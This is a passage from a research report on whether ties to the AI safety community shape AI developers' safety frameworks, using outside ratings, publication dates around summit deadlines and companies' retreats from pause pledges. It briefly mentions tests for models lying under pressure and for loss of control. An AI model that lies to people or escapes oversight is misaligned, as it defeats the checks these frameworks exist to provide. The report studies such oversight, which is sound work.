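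The six members of the Forum took the top six places, averaging 74.4% compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. Part of this gap is circular, because one of the 30 indicators is whether a company belongs to a forum that shares information about risks, and the researchers awarded that point largely for membership of this Forum. If all six members received the point, leaving it out would reduce the gap only from about 34 percentage points to about 32.

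Self-selection is a bigger problem. The members are mostly large companies that build leading models, while the other ten include Salesforce and Palantir, for which some of the promises made little sense. The members were also among the first seven companies to sign. Those seven averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that signed two months later, so early signing could explain the scores as well as membership does. Inflection, the only early signatory outside the Forum, scored 36.7%, which suggests that membership is the better explanation, but this is evidence from only one company.

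Founding members did better than Amazon and Meta, averaging about 78% compared with 67%. They may have learned more from being members longer, or they may have founded the Forum because they already cared more.

METR's count shows a similar divide between late adopters inside and outside the Forum. Among the members, Meta and Microsoft include all nine elements and Amazon includes eight. The six non-members average six, from Cohere's four to G42's nine. If membership made no difference, three companies picked at random from the nine late adopters would do at least as well as the Forum's three about 5% of the time. Boxenbaum and Jonsson report a similar pattern among American radio stations, which copied competitors in their own local markets and so became alike within a market but not across the country.

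This evidence favours an industry channel, but the channel may carry the safety community's ideas. Three of the Forum's four founders have strong ties to the community. If Microsoft learned from Anthropic's staff how to set a capability threshold, that was spillover from the community.

The Forum also seems to have spread paperwork more successfully than testing. One indicator measured whether a company had tried to provoke dangerous behaviour in all the areas it had promised to cover, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous systems. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met it. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to advertise the models.

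Companies' promises on model security can be far from their visible practice. The companies averaged 17% on it, and 11 of them scored zero. (The results section gives an average of 22.9%, which is impossible if 11 companies scored zero and none scored above 67%.) Meta, Cohere and NVIDIA were among the zeros, yet METR found weight security in all three companies' frameworks a year later. They may have improved in the meantime, kept their precautions secret to avoid helping thieves, or decoupled their promises from their practice. It isn't possible to tell which from public documents.

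### Can the theory be wrong?

Critics object that isomorphism can explain any outcome. If two companies' frameworks are alike, the companies conformed; if the frameworks differ, the companies faced conflicting pressures; and if a company's practice differs from its framework, the company decoupled the two. If a theory fits every result, the results give researchers no reason to prefer it to explanations based on the safety community's influence, commercial need or chance.

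Boxenbaum and Jonsson are sympathetic to the theory but accept much of this criticism. The original article didn't specify in what respect organizations should become similar, and later researchers chose their own measures. A study of British public organizations found a lot of isomorphism when it measured compliance with outside pressure, but much less when it measured convergence on a common practice. American colleges' programs grew more varied as the field matured. Boxenbaum and Jonsson conclude that researchers still need to turn isomorphism into a claim that evidence could refute.

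Beckert (2010) raises the related objection that institutional theories cannot explain why convergence and divergence occur together. Even scholars who emphasize divergence usually start from pressures toward similarity and then qualify them. The frameworks show both convergence and divergence, since every late adopter has an update clause but fewer than half promise elicitation.

Organisations may also be similar for the simpler reason that they face the same dangers. Two companies whose models can both help with hacking have the same reason to test for it, even if neither has heard of the other. Shared details that the danger doesn't explain, such as an unusual term or an arbitrary cut-off, are better evidence of copying.

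The theory is more useful if researchers state its predictions in advance. As of METR's December 2025 count, Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA had made no commitment to full elicitation. If normative pressure matters most, the commitment should appear first at whichever of them hires the most safety researchers. Mimetic pressure should produce wording close to that of an admired rival, and coercive pressure should affect only the companies that a new legal requirement covers. If none of the five adds the commitment, the theory has failed for that element, and researchers should say so instead of inventing a conflicting pressure to explain the result.

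## Scores of thoroughness as outcome measures

In METR's count of common elements, a framework that covers elicitation in one sentence counts the same as one that covers it in several pages. Some outside raters score how thorough each developer's framework or testing is. If these scores are sound, they support the fourth premise of the natural experiment, that observers can measure testing the same way at every developer. The best-known ratings come from SaferAI, the Future of Life Institute and AI Lab Watch.

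### How the raters work

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk, score the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria. The criteria are grouped into four equally weighted dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis (mainly thresholds), risk treatment (safeguards, security and monitoring) and governance. Each criterion has a checklist. A framework scores 0% on a criterion if it does not address it, 25% if it covers it partly, 50% if moderately well, and so on up to 100%. Phrases such as "we may consider" score lower than firm promises.

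SaferAI scores only frameworks. The first edition of its ratings, in 2024, also counted research papers and model cards, the reports that accompany new models. The researchers dropped these partly because some companies publish far more than others, and partly because a test a company ran once may not be a lasting practice. For example, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming (an unscripted search for unexpected dangers) in 2022, but SaferAI doesn't assume the practice continues unless the current framework mentions it.

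The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index covers much more. Its 37 indicators, grouped into six domains, range from testing to whistleblowing and military contracts. The institute's staff collect the evidence, and seven outside experts assign letter grades in the domains they know. Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages their grades and keeps the individual ones confidential, so outsiders can't check how closely the experts agreed.

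AI Lab Watch is the work of one researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman, who scored seven companies on categories such as capability testing, security and safety research. He calls the scores and weights "largely judgment calls" and says he endorses the site's text more than its numbers. He stopped maintaining the site in September 2025.

| Rating | Evidence | Developers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
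| SaferAI | Safety frameworks | 12 | Test reports, and companies without a framework |
| Future of Life Institute | Public documents, benchmarks, news, company survey | 9 | Amazon, Microsoft and most other late adopters |
| AI Lab Watch | Public information | 7 | Amazon, Mistral, and anything after September 2025 |

The institute's risk assessment domain and AI Lab Watch's testing category come closest to measuring dangerous capability testing. The overall scores are less suitable because both raters also give companies credit for mentoring outside safety researchers, which counted as a tie to the safety community when the eight developers were coded.

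### The gap in SaferAI's scores

SaferAI's table allows a simple comparison between the three pioneers and the late adopters.

| Group | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Pioneers | Anthropic 34%, OpenAI 33%, Google DeepMind 20% | 29.0% |
| Late adopters | G42 24%, Meta 21%, Microsoft 18%, Amazon 18%, xAI 16%, NVIDIA 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10%, Cohere 8% | 15.8% |

The gap is 13.2 points. Of the 220 possible groups of three among the twelve developers, only three produce a gap this large. Each of those groups contains Anthropic, OpenAI and one of Google DeepMind, Meta or G42. If the pioneers were no different from any other three developers, a gap this large would appear by chance about 1.4% of the time.

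Anthropic and OpenAI account for most of the gap. Google DeepMind scores only about four points above the late adopters' average, and two late adopters score higher than it does.

This calculation accounts for chance but not confounding. The pioneers also had more capable models, more worried founders and more time to revise their frameworks. Comparing them only with Meta and xAI, the late adopters nearest the frontier in 2025, crudely allows for capability. The gap then falls to 10.5 points, and two of the ten possible groups of three match it. With only five developers, even a perfect separation between the groups would happen by chance one time in ten, so this comparison cannot provide strong evidence.

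The result also depends on how a study treats companies that published no framework. SaferAI leaves them out. If the six Seoul signatories without a framework each got a zero, the average for weakly tied developers would fall to 9.5% and the gap would grow to 19.5 points. A zero is a fair score for a missing document, but it may greatly underestimate the company's testing.

These scores describe frameworks from 2025. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and SaferAI updated its ratings that July, so the gap may have changed.

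### What the gap consists of

Averages for each dimension show where the pioneers are ahead.

| Dimension | Pioneers | All nine late adopters | Meta and xAI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 26.7% | 13.3% | 22.5% |
| Risk analysis | 23.3% | 14.7% | 24.0% |
| Risk treatment | 35.3% | 15.8% | 12.5% |
| Risk governance | 31.7% | 19.1% | 15.5% |

The pioneers lead the nine late adopters in all four dimensions, so changing the dimensions' weights could make the gap as small as about nine points or as large as about 20, but could not reverse it.

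The pioneers compare less favourably with Meta and xAI. These two late adopters score slightly higher in risk analysis, which covers the thresholds that trigger safeguards. They score far lower in risk treatment and governance, but much of what SaferAI measures in those categories isn't testing. Risk treatment covers promises about security and filters as well as commitments to keep checking a model against its thresholds, so a company that tests its models carefully could still lose many points for weak security.

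SaferAI publishes its score, reasoning and supporting quotations for all 780 combinations of developer and criterion, so a better analysis is possible. A researcher who hasn't yet seen the scores could pick out the criteria that concern testing, then recalculate the gap from those alone.

Some criteria can't show whether ties to the safety community matter, because every company does badly on them. No framework scores above 10% on looking for unknown risks, and none reaches 25% on defining how much risk is acceptable. The Future of Life Institute's index has a similar problem with human uplift trials, since no company ran one on the flagship model that the institute assessed. Such criteria may still reveal an important weakness in the industry.

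### Disagreement over Meta and Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has strong ties to the safety community, and Meta had few when the 2025 ratings came out. The raters disagree about how much the two companies differ.

| Rating | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| SaferAI, 2025 frameworks | 21% | 20% |
| AI Lab Watch, 2025 | 5% | 20% |
| Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | 1.10 | 2.08 |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | 1.32 | 2.01 |

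Stelling and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in what the raters assess. Meta's framework spells out threat scenarios and makes detailed commitments to monitor models after release. Google DeepMind's relies more on optional wording, such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The other raters also consider model cards and research, where Google DeepMind does better. In Stein-Perlman's (2025) scorecard, Google DeepMind leads in planning for dangerous capabilities, with 26% against 14% for Anthropic and 0% for OpenAI.

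Meta's lead over Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ratings is also fragile. Google DeepMind scores seven points higher in risk treatment and lower in the other three dimensions. If risk treatment counted for 35% of the total instead of 25%, with the rest shared equally, Google DeepMind would overtake Meta. A few judgement calls could have the same effect. The middle steps of the rating scale are 25 points apart, and moving one criterion by one of these steps changes the total by about 0.4 points on average, so three such changes would cover the difference.

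Differences in scope and weights may not explain all of the disagreement. The institute's experts graded frameworks as a separate domain and had access to SaferAI's indicators and much of its evidence. They gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C−, whereas SaferAI had ranked Meta higher. Both companies had revised their frameworks by then, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that people can reach different verdicts on similar material.

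Investors have a comparable problem with ESG ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance performance. In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) found that correlations between six agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. They traced 56% of the divergence to agencies measuring the same attribute differently, 38% to differences in which attributes they covered, and 6% to how they weighted them. They also found a rater effect, in which an agency's overall view of a company influenced its scores on specific points. An expert who admires Anthropic's research might similarly read a vague passage in its framework generously.

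SaferAI's overall scores and the institute's July 2026 scores have a correlation of about 0.87 across the five developers both rated. That is higher than the correlation between any pair of ESG agencies' ratings, but the sample is small and the raters share material.

The raters disagree more about the size of the gap than about who is ahead. SaferAI and AI Lab Watch both score the pioneers as well as Meta, Microsoft and xAI. In SaferAI's ratings, the pioneers average 29.0% and the other three average 18.3%, a ratio of about 1.6. In AI Lab Watch's capability testing category, the averages are 35.7% and 4.3%, a ratio of about eight.

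If both sets of scores are roughly right, late adopters have copied the pioneers' documents much more successfully than their tests, as we would expect from decoupling. That would support the view that ties matter for how well a company tests. But Stein-Perlman may simply mark weak testing more harshly than SaferAI marks weak promises. Percentages on such different scales don't have a common meaning. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, a reader of Stein-Perlman asked what a score of 50% or 37% was supposed to mean, and a defender of the numbers replied that they were much better than nothing or any existing substitute.

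### Raters from the safety community

All three ratings come from people who worry about catastrophic AI risk. The Future of Life Institute exists to reduce large-scale risks, and Stein-Perlman writes on his site that he fears an existential catastrophe. SaferAI explained its ratings in *Towards quantitative AI risk management*, a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with safety researchers. David Krueger, one of the institute's seven experts, helps grade the outcome and also helped create a measure of the treatment, because he initiated the 2023 statement on extinction risk that served as evidence of ties when the eight developers were coded.

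Raters like these could favour companies that employ their friends, but some evidence suggests the opposite. One of the institute's reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the panel gave no company an overall grade above C+.

A more serious problem arises when raters share some developers' idea of what counts as thorough. Cohere's framework openly leaves out self-replication and some other risks, on the grounds that research on them is immature and often lacks clear threat models. Yet SaferAI gives Cohere no more than 10% on its criterion for justifying such exclusions. SaferAI may have wanted a more detailed argument, but a rater who shared Cohere's doubts would probably have scored it higher.

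The criteria may also favour companies whose documents resemble the pioneers'. SaferAI expects companies to pair each danger threshold with a matching safeguard threshold, the "if-then" structure that METR promoted in 2023. Cohere and NVIDIA, which emphasize particular uses of AI, fit this structure less well. Mistral objected more broadly to the institute's index, telling AFP that the index's framework doesn't suit the company's approach to developing models, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*.

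SaferAI has a good reply to this objection. It took its criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and in its forum post it criticizes all three pioneers for leaving out basic parts of risk management, including a defined limit on acceptable risk. Late adopters also lead on some criteria. Meta and xAI have the two highest scores for risk modeling (working out step by step how a danger could lead to harm). A framework that matched the best company on every criterion would score 51%, far above Anthropic's 34%.

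The gap between pioneers and late adopters is 13 points, nearly half of the pioneers' average score. Bias seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, given that Google DeepMind comes fifth on the rubric, but it could more easily explain part of it.

Some criteria also favor closed models. AI Lab Watch has one category for protecting weights from theft and another for preventing misuse through a developer's API. Meta, which was still publishing its best models' weights in mid-2025, scored 0% on both. A low score is reasonable for rating how dangerous a company's practices are. In a study of ties to the safety community, however, it means that the outcome partly reflects openness, and adjusting for openness may not fully remove that effect.

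### Ratings that share evidence

The three raters don't work independently, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they did. The Future of Life Institute takes its framework indicators and the underlying evidence from SaferAI. For safety research, it relies partly on AI Lab Watch's list of papers.

The institute's own experts assign the grades, and frameworks are only one of its six domains. Dropping that domain is a simple way to check how much the overlap with SaferAI matters. With letter grades converted to points, the pioneers lead Meta and xAI by 1.45 points across all six domains and by 1.54 points without frameworks. The overlap doesn't create the gap, though the remaining domains still include measures of ties and of practices other than testing.

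### Promises and practice

A framework score can go up while a company's conduct gets worse. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to share evaluation results. Grok 4 also exceeded the hacking thresholds in xAI's draft framework. A month later, xAI left those thresholds out of the final version.

xAI scored 5% for risk identification in the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025), a July score sheet with the same numbered criteria as SaferAI's, and 22% in SaferAI's later table. The score rose because xAI's new framework included threat scenarios, even though the company had just broken a promise about reporting its tests. Its governance score fell from 23% in the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025) to 16% in SaferAI's table.

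Changes in these scores may partly reflect changes in how raters read a document. Meta's score for risk modeling fell from 69% on the July 2025 sheet to 41% in SaferAI's table. Meta revised its framework that month, so the new text may have deserved a lower score, or the scorers may have become stricter.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that taking frameworks at face value can cause errors in both directions. A company with strong internal practices and a short document will score too low, while one that makes detailed promises and ignores them will score too high. Companies also get credit for having a process, whether or not it works. A company could get credit for a clear threshold even if it is too high to catch a dangerous model in time.

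California's law may make the scores harder to interpret. It allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, which gives the company's lawyers a reason to replace "will" with "may" in the framework. SaferAI would then lower the company's score, even if the company kept running the same tests.

### G42's third place

G42 comes third in SaferAI's table, ahead of Meta, Microsoft and Google DeepMind. SaferAI and METR both helped write G42's framework. SaferAI discloses its role, but it still scored a document it had helped write.

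G42's third place could be good evidence that the safety community improves what companies write. G42 adopted a framework late and had no history of safety work comparable to Google DeepMind's, but with expert help it produced a framework that was more complete than Google DeepMind's by SaferAI's criteria. But people who know what a rubric rewards can also help a company score well without making it safer. G42 did best in governance, with 38%, second only to Anthropic's 49%. Without that dimension it would drop to fifth. Companies can also copy good wording from other industries most easily in governance, such as a description of who owns each risk.

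METR's count of common elements can't settle the matter, because METR found all nine in G42's framework but also helped write it. The Future of Life Institute and AI Lab Watch don't rate G42. Someone with no connection to either nonprofit would need to score the framework, and preferably G42's test results too.

G42 has little effect on the overall comparison. Leaving it out raises the gap between pioneers and late adopters from 13.2 points to about 14. Moving it to the strongly tied group, because of the help it received, lowers the gap to 13.0 points.

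### Scoring test reports blind

A better measure would score what developers report about their tests without telling the scorers which company wrote each report. Stein-Perlman began assessing such reports in a June 2025 post, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, but he knew which company had written each one.

A blind study could work as follows:

1. Choose one report per developer, covering the first model it released above a fixed level of capability.
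2. Remove company and model names, and replace distinctive terms such as "Critical Capability Levels" with ordinary words.
3. Publish the scoring rules before anyone reads the reports. They should ask which dangers the developer tested for, how hard it tried to draw out the model's abilities, and whether the results support its conclusions.
4. Give each report to several scorers, including some from outside the safety community, such as biosecurity specialists and auditors of medical devices.
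5. Ask the scorers to guess who wrote each report, to check whether the blinding worked.

Blinding would be imperfect, because a specialist might recognize Anthropic's test methods even with the names removed. If scorers guess the developer correctly much more often than chance, the study should at least compare the scores given by those who guessed right with the scores given by those who didn't.

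The study should also publish how often scorers agreed, and correct that figure for luck. A standard measure is Cohen's kappa:

*kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)*

Two people who each answer yes half the time, at random, will agree on 50% of questions. If two scorers with that same rate of yes answers agreed on 76%, as the scorers of the White House commitments did at first, kappa would be 0.52, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

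Missing reports need separate treatment. Suppose strongly tied developers average 60 points, three weakly tied ones average 40, and a fourth weakly tied developer publishes no report. If its unpublished tests would score zero, the weakly tied average is 30 and the gap is 30 points. If they would score 60, the average is 45 and the gap is 15. Reporting both gaps is more honest than choosing one.

Even a blind score would still depend on what developers choose to write. A more direct measure is to have outsiders test the same model and see what the developer missed:

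*missed capability = best score that outside testers achieve − score the developer reported*

If a developer reports that its model solves 30% of a set of hacking challenges, and an outside team gets it to solve 50%, the developer missed 20 percentage points. Measuring this gap doesn't require deciding what a good framework looks like. The outside team should have a similar budget and use only tools that existed when the developer ran its tests, or every developer will look careless. Any well-funded team could do this for open-weight models, but the developer of a closed model would have to grant deep access, and developers with strong ties to the safety community are probably the most likely to agree.

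## What the timing of late adoption shows

How well a developer tests is hard to score, but the date on which it first published a safety framework is usually on record. Dates are useful because the rival explanations of late adoption predict different patterns:

- If a developer's own ties matter most, strongly tied developers should publish first. Others should follow soon after they hire safety researchers or start working with a nonprofit.
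- If developers respond to a common deadline, many should publish just before it, whatever their ties.
- If they imitate rivals, adoption should speed up as more rivals publish.
- If they respond to their own models' abilities, the dates should be scattered, because companies approach dangerous levels of capability at different times.

### When the twelve frameworks appeared

| Developer | First framework | Timing relative to summits |
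|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Weeks before the UK summit |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Weeks after the UK summit |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Days before Seoul |
| Naver | Mid-2024 | Soon after Seoul |
| Magic | July 2024 | Two months after Seoul |
| Meta | 3 February 2025 | A week before Paris |
| G42 | 6 February 2025 | Four days before Paris |
| Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon | Early February 2025 | Within about a week of Paris |
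| xAI | 10 February 2025 (draft) | Opening day in Paris |
| NVIDIA | By March 2025 | Unclear |

The top of the table fits the idea that ties matter. If Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI count as the strongly tied developers of 2023 and the other eight as weakly tied, a random order would put strongly tied developers in all of the first three places only 1.8% of the time. But those three developers also had worried leaders and very capable models, and we can't tell from the order which of these causes mattered.

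The order in which the late adopters published their frameworks doesn't match the strength of their ties well. xAI had a prominent safety adviser and two co-founders who had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, yet it published its framework a week after Meta, which then had no known ties. xAI was a young company, so it may have needed more time. Meta published its first framework before it hired Alexandr Wang, so that tie can't explain why it published.

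G42 had new contact with the safety community, since METR and SaferAI helped it write its framework. But Cabral, in *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches AI safety framework amid global concern*, describes the framework as the culmination of pledges including the one G42 made in Seoul. The nonprofits may have improved the text without affecting when G42 published it.

### The rush before the Paris summit

At the Seoul summit, which opened on 21 May 2024, companies without a framework promised to publish one before the next summit. That summit opened in Paris 265 days later, on 10 February 2025. If each of the nine late adopters had picked a day at random from that period, each would have had about a 3.8% chance (10 in 265) of landing in the last ten days. The expected number of companies publishing in those ten days would have been about 0.34.

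Six of them did. The chance of that many is:

*chance of at least six = sum, for k from 6 to 9, of C(9, k) × 0.038ᵏ × 0.962⁹⁻ᵏ ≈ 1 in 4.5 million*

Here C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k companies from nine. The exact dates for Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon are less certain than the others, so the table below also shows the result if some of those three fell outside the ten days.

| Late adopters in the last ten days | Chance of at least that many |
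|---|---|
| 3 (Meta, G42 and xAI only) | 1 in 260 |
| 4 | 1 in 4,600 |
| 5 | 1 in 118,000 |
| 6 | 1 in 4.5 million |

The most cautious count is still hard to reconcile with an even spread. Including NVIDIA among the nine also favors the chance explanation, because NVIDIA may have published after the summit.

Adoption then stopped. METR counted twelve frameworks in March 2025 and the same twelve that December, and six Seoul signatories still had none. Of the 17 signatories that lacked a framework at the Seoul summit, nine had published one by March. If each of the remaining six had had the same nine-in-17 chance of publishing over the following months, the chance that none would publish was only about 1%. The six were probably more reluctant than the companies that had already published, which would make the true chance of none publishing higher. Still, a deadline explains the sudden stop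 better than a gradual spread does.

The deadline affected when companies published a framework more than whether they published one. The six signatories that missed it apparently faced consequences too small to change their decisions. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that two of them, Mistral and Z.ai, still had no framework.

Model capability explains the rush less well. Companies as different as Cohere, Amazon and xAI are unlikely to have built dangerous models in the same week. xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* covered only future models not yet in development. That excluded Grok 3, xAI's most capable model at the time, which it released a week after the draft. If xAI had been worried about what Grok 3 could do, it would probably have written a framework that applied to it.

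### How doctors adopted tetracycline

Meta published its framework on 3 February, and at least two more companies, probably five, followed by the 10th. A researcher who looked only at the order might also see this as imitation, with each framework prompting the next.

In the 1950s, the sociologists James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel reached a similar conclusion about doctors' adoption of tetracycline, then a new antibiotic. They used pharmacy records to date the first prescription by each of 125 doctors in four Illinois cities, and asked the doctors which colleagues they turned to for advice, discussion and friendship. Doctors with more connections tended to adopt the drug sooner. The study became a classic example of social contagion, in which a practice spreads from person to person.

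In *Medical Innovation Revisited* (2001), Christophe Van den Bulte and Gary Lilien reanalyzed the data and added figures on how heavily drug companies advertised tetracycline, which the earlier researchers had left out. Once they controlled for marketing, the contagion effect disappeared. They also argued that there was little reason to expect contagion, given what doctors already knew about the drug. Marketing had reached many doctors over the same months, so their adoption dates looked connected even if the doctors had not influenced one another.

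For AI developers, the Seoul deadline could have had the same effect as the advertising. It applied to every signatory at once, and few companies could draft a framework, have lawyers review it and get executives to approve it in the week after Meta published. Imitation should have been strongest after March 2025, when a hesitant company had twelve examples to copy, yet no new company published that year.

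Rivals may still have influenced late adopters in subtler ways. A company that spent months writing its framework could study the pioneers' frameworks while it wrote. Williams and Freund state in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that many companies modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's. Companies may also have been more willing to keep their promise because they expected competitors to keep theirs.

The comparison with tetracycline fails in one respect. Drug companies were outsiders to the doctors' circle, so evidence that marketing explained the pattern weakened the case that doctors influenced each other. The safety community helped shape what companies promised in Seoul, so a rush caused by the deadline may be spillover from the community. The dates can't show whether it is, because companies would have rushed in the same way to meet a deadline that governments had set without the community's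 influence.

### The same deadline, different texts

A common deadline also can't explain why the frameworks differ so much. G42 and Cohere published within days of each other, but METR found all nine of its common elements in G42's framework and only four in Cohere's. Ties to the safety community may have affected a framework's content even where the deadline determined its publication date.

xAI's draft contains a good example. For loss of control, it proposed using MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure. Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, was one of MASK's authors, and the paper describing it did not come out until March 2025, after xAI had published the draft. Any company could have found MASK after that. Using it in February suggests that xAI learned of it through Hendrycks or one of his co-authors.

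The draft also proposed testing models' "utility functions", meaning what they appear to value, and cited another paper that Hendrycks co-wrote. So although xAI published on the opening day of the summit, its ties probably influenced which tests it chose. Those ties may not have improved the tests, though, since the proposed limit on lying was so easy to meet.

### xAI's promises and deadlines

xAI has revised its framework often enough to allow a comparison of several dates at one company.

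| Date | What xAI did | Nearest deadline or event |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February 2025 | Published a draft | Paris summit opened that day |
| 20 February 2025 | Published a second draft | None obvious |
| May 2025 | Missed its own deadline | It had promised an update within three months |
| 20 August 2025 | Published a final version | EU duties had begun on 2 August |
| 30 December 2025 | Rewrote the framework | California's law took effect two days later |
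| 30 June 2026 | Rewrote it again | EU enforcement began 33 days later |

xAI was 102 days late keeping its own promise, counting from the first draft. It was on time for the summit, California's law and EU enforcement. This suggests that xAI responds more to outside deadlines than to its own, though three outside deadlines are not many.

The August version is the hardest to explain. It came shortly after the EU's duties began, but also six weeks after xAI released Grok 4 without the report it had promised. xAI may have been responding to the law or to its critics, or it may just have finished a late document.

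If relevant summits, laws and promises create six evenly spaced deadlines a year, about half of all days fall within the 30 days before one. A match between dates therefore means little unless something in the text supports it.

The text of xAI's frameworks supports the match with California's law. In August, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) focused on misuse that could cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In December, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) adopted the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It is unlikely that xAI made this change independently of the law, which took effect two days later.

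The December version reflected the law, but it also cited safety practices from the Frontier Model Forum, whose six members did not include xAI. By June 2026, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) no longer cited the Forum among its standards and instead followed the EU Code's method of identifying risks. One company's framework can therefore show signs of influence from an adviser, an industry association and two governments within 17 months.

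### The order of the retreat

Developers can copy each other in weakening safety commitments as well as in making them. Anthropic had long described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm until it had adequate safeguards. On 24 February 2026, it dropped the implied promise to pause. The table also gives the dates of the retreats that the Future of Life Institute reports at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

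| Date | Developer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Made it easier to lower safeguards if a rival lacked equivalent ones |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Allowed weaker safeguards in response to rivals, under certain conditions |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped its pause commitment |
| 7 April 2026 | Meta | Removed "stop development" from a key sentence |
| By 17 April 2026 | Google DeepMind | Effectively voided earlier pause commitments, according to the institute |

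The last two months of this sequence look like imitation. Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Meta revised its framework 42 days later. In the earlier version, Meta had promised to stop development if a model reached the critical risk threshold and Meta could not reduce the risk. Meta now promises only to "implement the measures outlined in Table 1". The earlier sentence also referred to that table, so the change doesn't prove that Meta has ruled out a pause, but it makes the promise less explicit.

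Meta had another reason to publish in April, because it launched Muse Spark the next day. It had probably started work on the framework's new sections and safety reports before Anthropic's announcement. But deleting two words takes little time, so Meta could have done that after reading Anthropic's new policy.

The earlier entries make it harder to say who copied whom. OpenAI allowed itself to relax its safeguards in response to competitors ten months before Anthropic dropped its pledge. It could do so only if this did not raise the overall risk of severe harm, if it admitted the change publicly and if its safeguards remained more protective than its rival's. But six months before OpenAI's change, Anthropic had broadened its own exception, which originally applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. Either company could have led the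 retreat, depending on which change one counts as its start.

Common causes could also explain the pattern. Competition was intense, and Anthropic argued that a company that paused alone would fall behind less responsible rivals. Pause pledges also become harder to keep as models approach the thresholds, and Anthropic said its old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached one. California's fines for breaking a framework gave developers another reason to remove firm promises in 2026. But the fines can't explain OpenAI's change in April 2025, and Anthropic had a separate document for complying with the law.

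The case that Meta or Google DeepMind imitated Anthropic would be stronger if either had cited Anthropic's decision or adopted the unusual features of its new policy. In that policy, Anthropic separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and promises a risk report every three to six months. Meta's new reports mainly accompany model releases, so they don't look like a copy of Anthropic's.

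Competitor clauses build some imitation into the policies themselves. In Anthropic's new policy, imitation can also work toward stronger safeguards, because the company promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if there is strong evidence that they are more effective and the cost is similar. A future change in one company's practice could therefore spread without any change in other companies' ties to the safety community.

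### Drafting, anticipation and delay

Publication dates record the end of a process that may have taken months. Suppose a safety researcher hired in June 2024 spent eight months persuading one company's executives to accept a framework, while another company asked its lawyers to write one in January 2025. Both companies might have published on 6 February, even though ties to the safety community would explain the first framework and the deadline would explain the second.

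Developers also respond to rules before they take effect. WSGR Data Advisor's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) set out the California law's requirements in October, months before most of them applied. A study that dated legal pressure from January would classify xAI's December framework as voluntary. It would be better to date that pressure from when companies first had good reason to expect the law, though that date is harder to choose and may differ by company.

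A developer can also publish a framework well before following it. Cabral reports that G42 planned to spend the first six months after publication setting up basic security measures, and to have the framework fully in operation within a year. A researcher who treated the publication date, 6 February 2025, as the day G42 began following its framework could be wrong by up to a year.

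## Comparisons that could still isolate community influence

Four designs might isolate community influence somewhat better than comparing publication dates or thoroughness scores. Researchers can compare which dangers developers cover, calculate how strong a confounder would have to be to explain the differences between developers, follow one developer as its ties change, or reconstruct how a company wrote its framework. Publication dates can't separate the effect of a developer's ties from the effect of deadlines, and thoroughness scores can't separate it from the effects of capability or founders' beliefs.

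### Dangers that mainly the safety community worried about

Loss of control and the possibility that AI might speed up its own development by automating AI research are more distinctively the safety community's concerns than hacking or biological weapons are. If ties to the community affect testing, strongly tied developers should therefore lead weakly tied ones by more in testing for those two dangers than in testing for hacking and biological weapons. This comparison assumes that confounders such as a large budget would raise coverage of every danger about equally.

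METR lists the dangers that each of the twelve frameworks covered in December 2025.

| Developer | Chemical or biological weapons | Cyberattacks | Loss of control or automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes, still under study | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Magic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Naver | Yes | Not listed | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
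| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | No |
| NVIDIA | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cohere | No | Malware only | No |

All three pioneers cover at least one of the distinctive dangers, loss of control and automated AI research, compared with five of the nine late adopters, a gap of 44 percentage points. The gap is 11 points for weapons and, if Cohere's entry on malware doesn't count, 22 for cyberattacks. Ties to the safety community would produce this pattern, but so could chance. Eight of the twelve developers cover at least one of the distinctive dangers, so three developers picked at random would all do so about 25% of the time (56 of the 220 possible groups).

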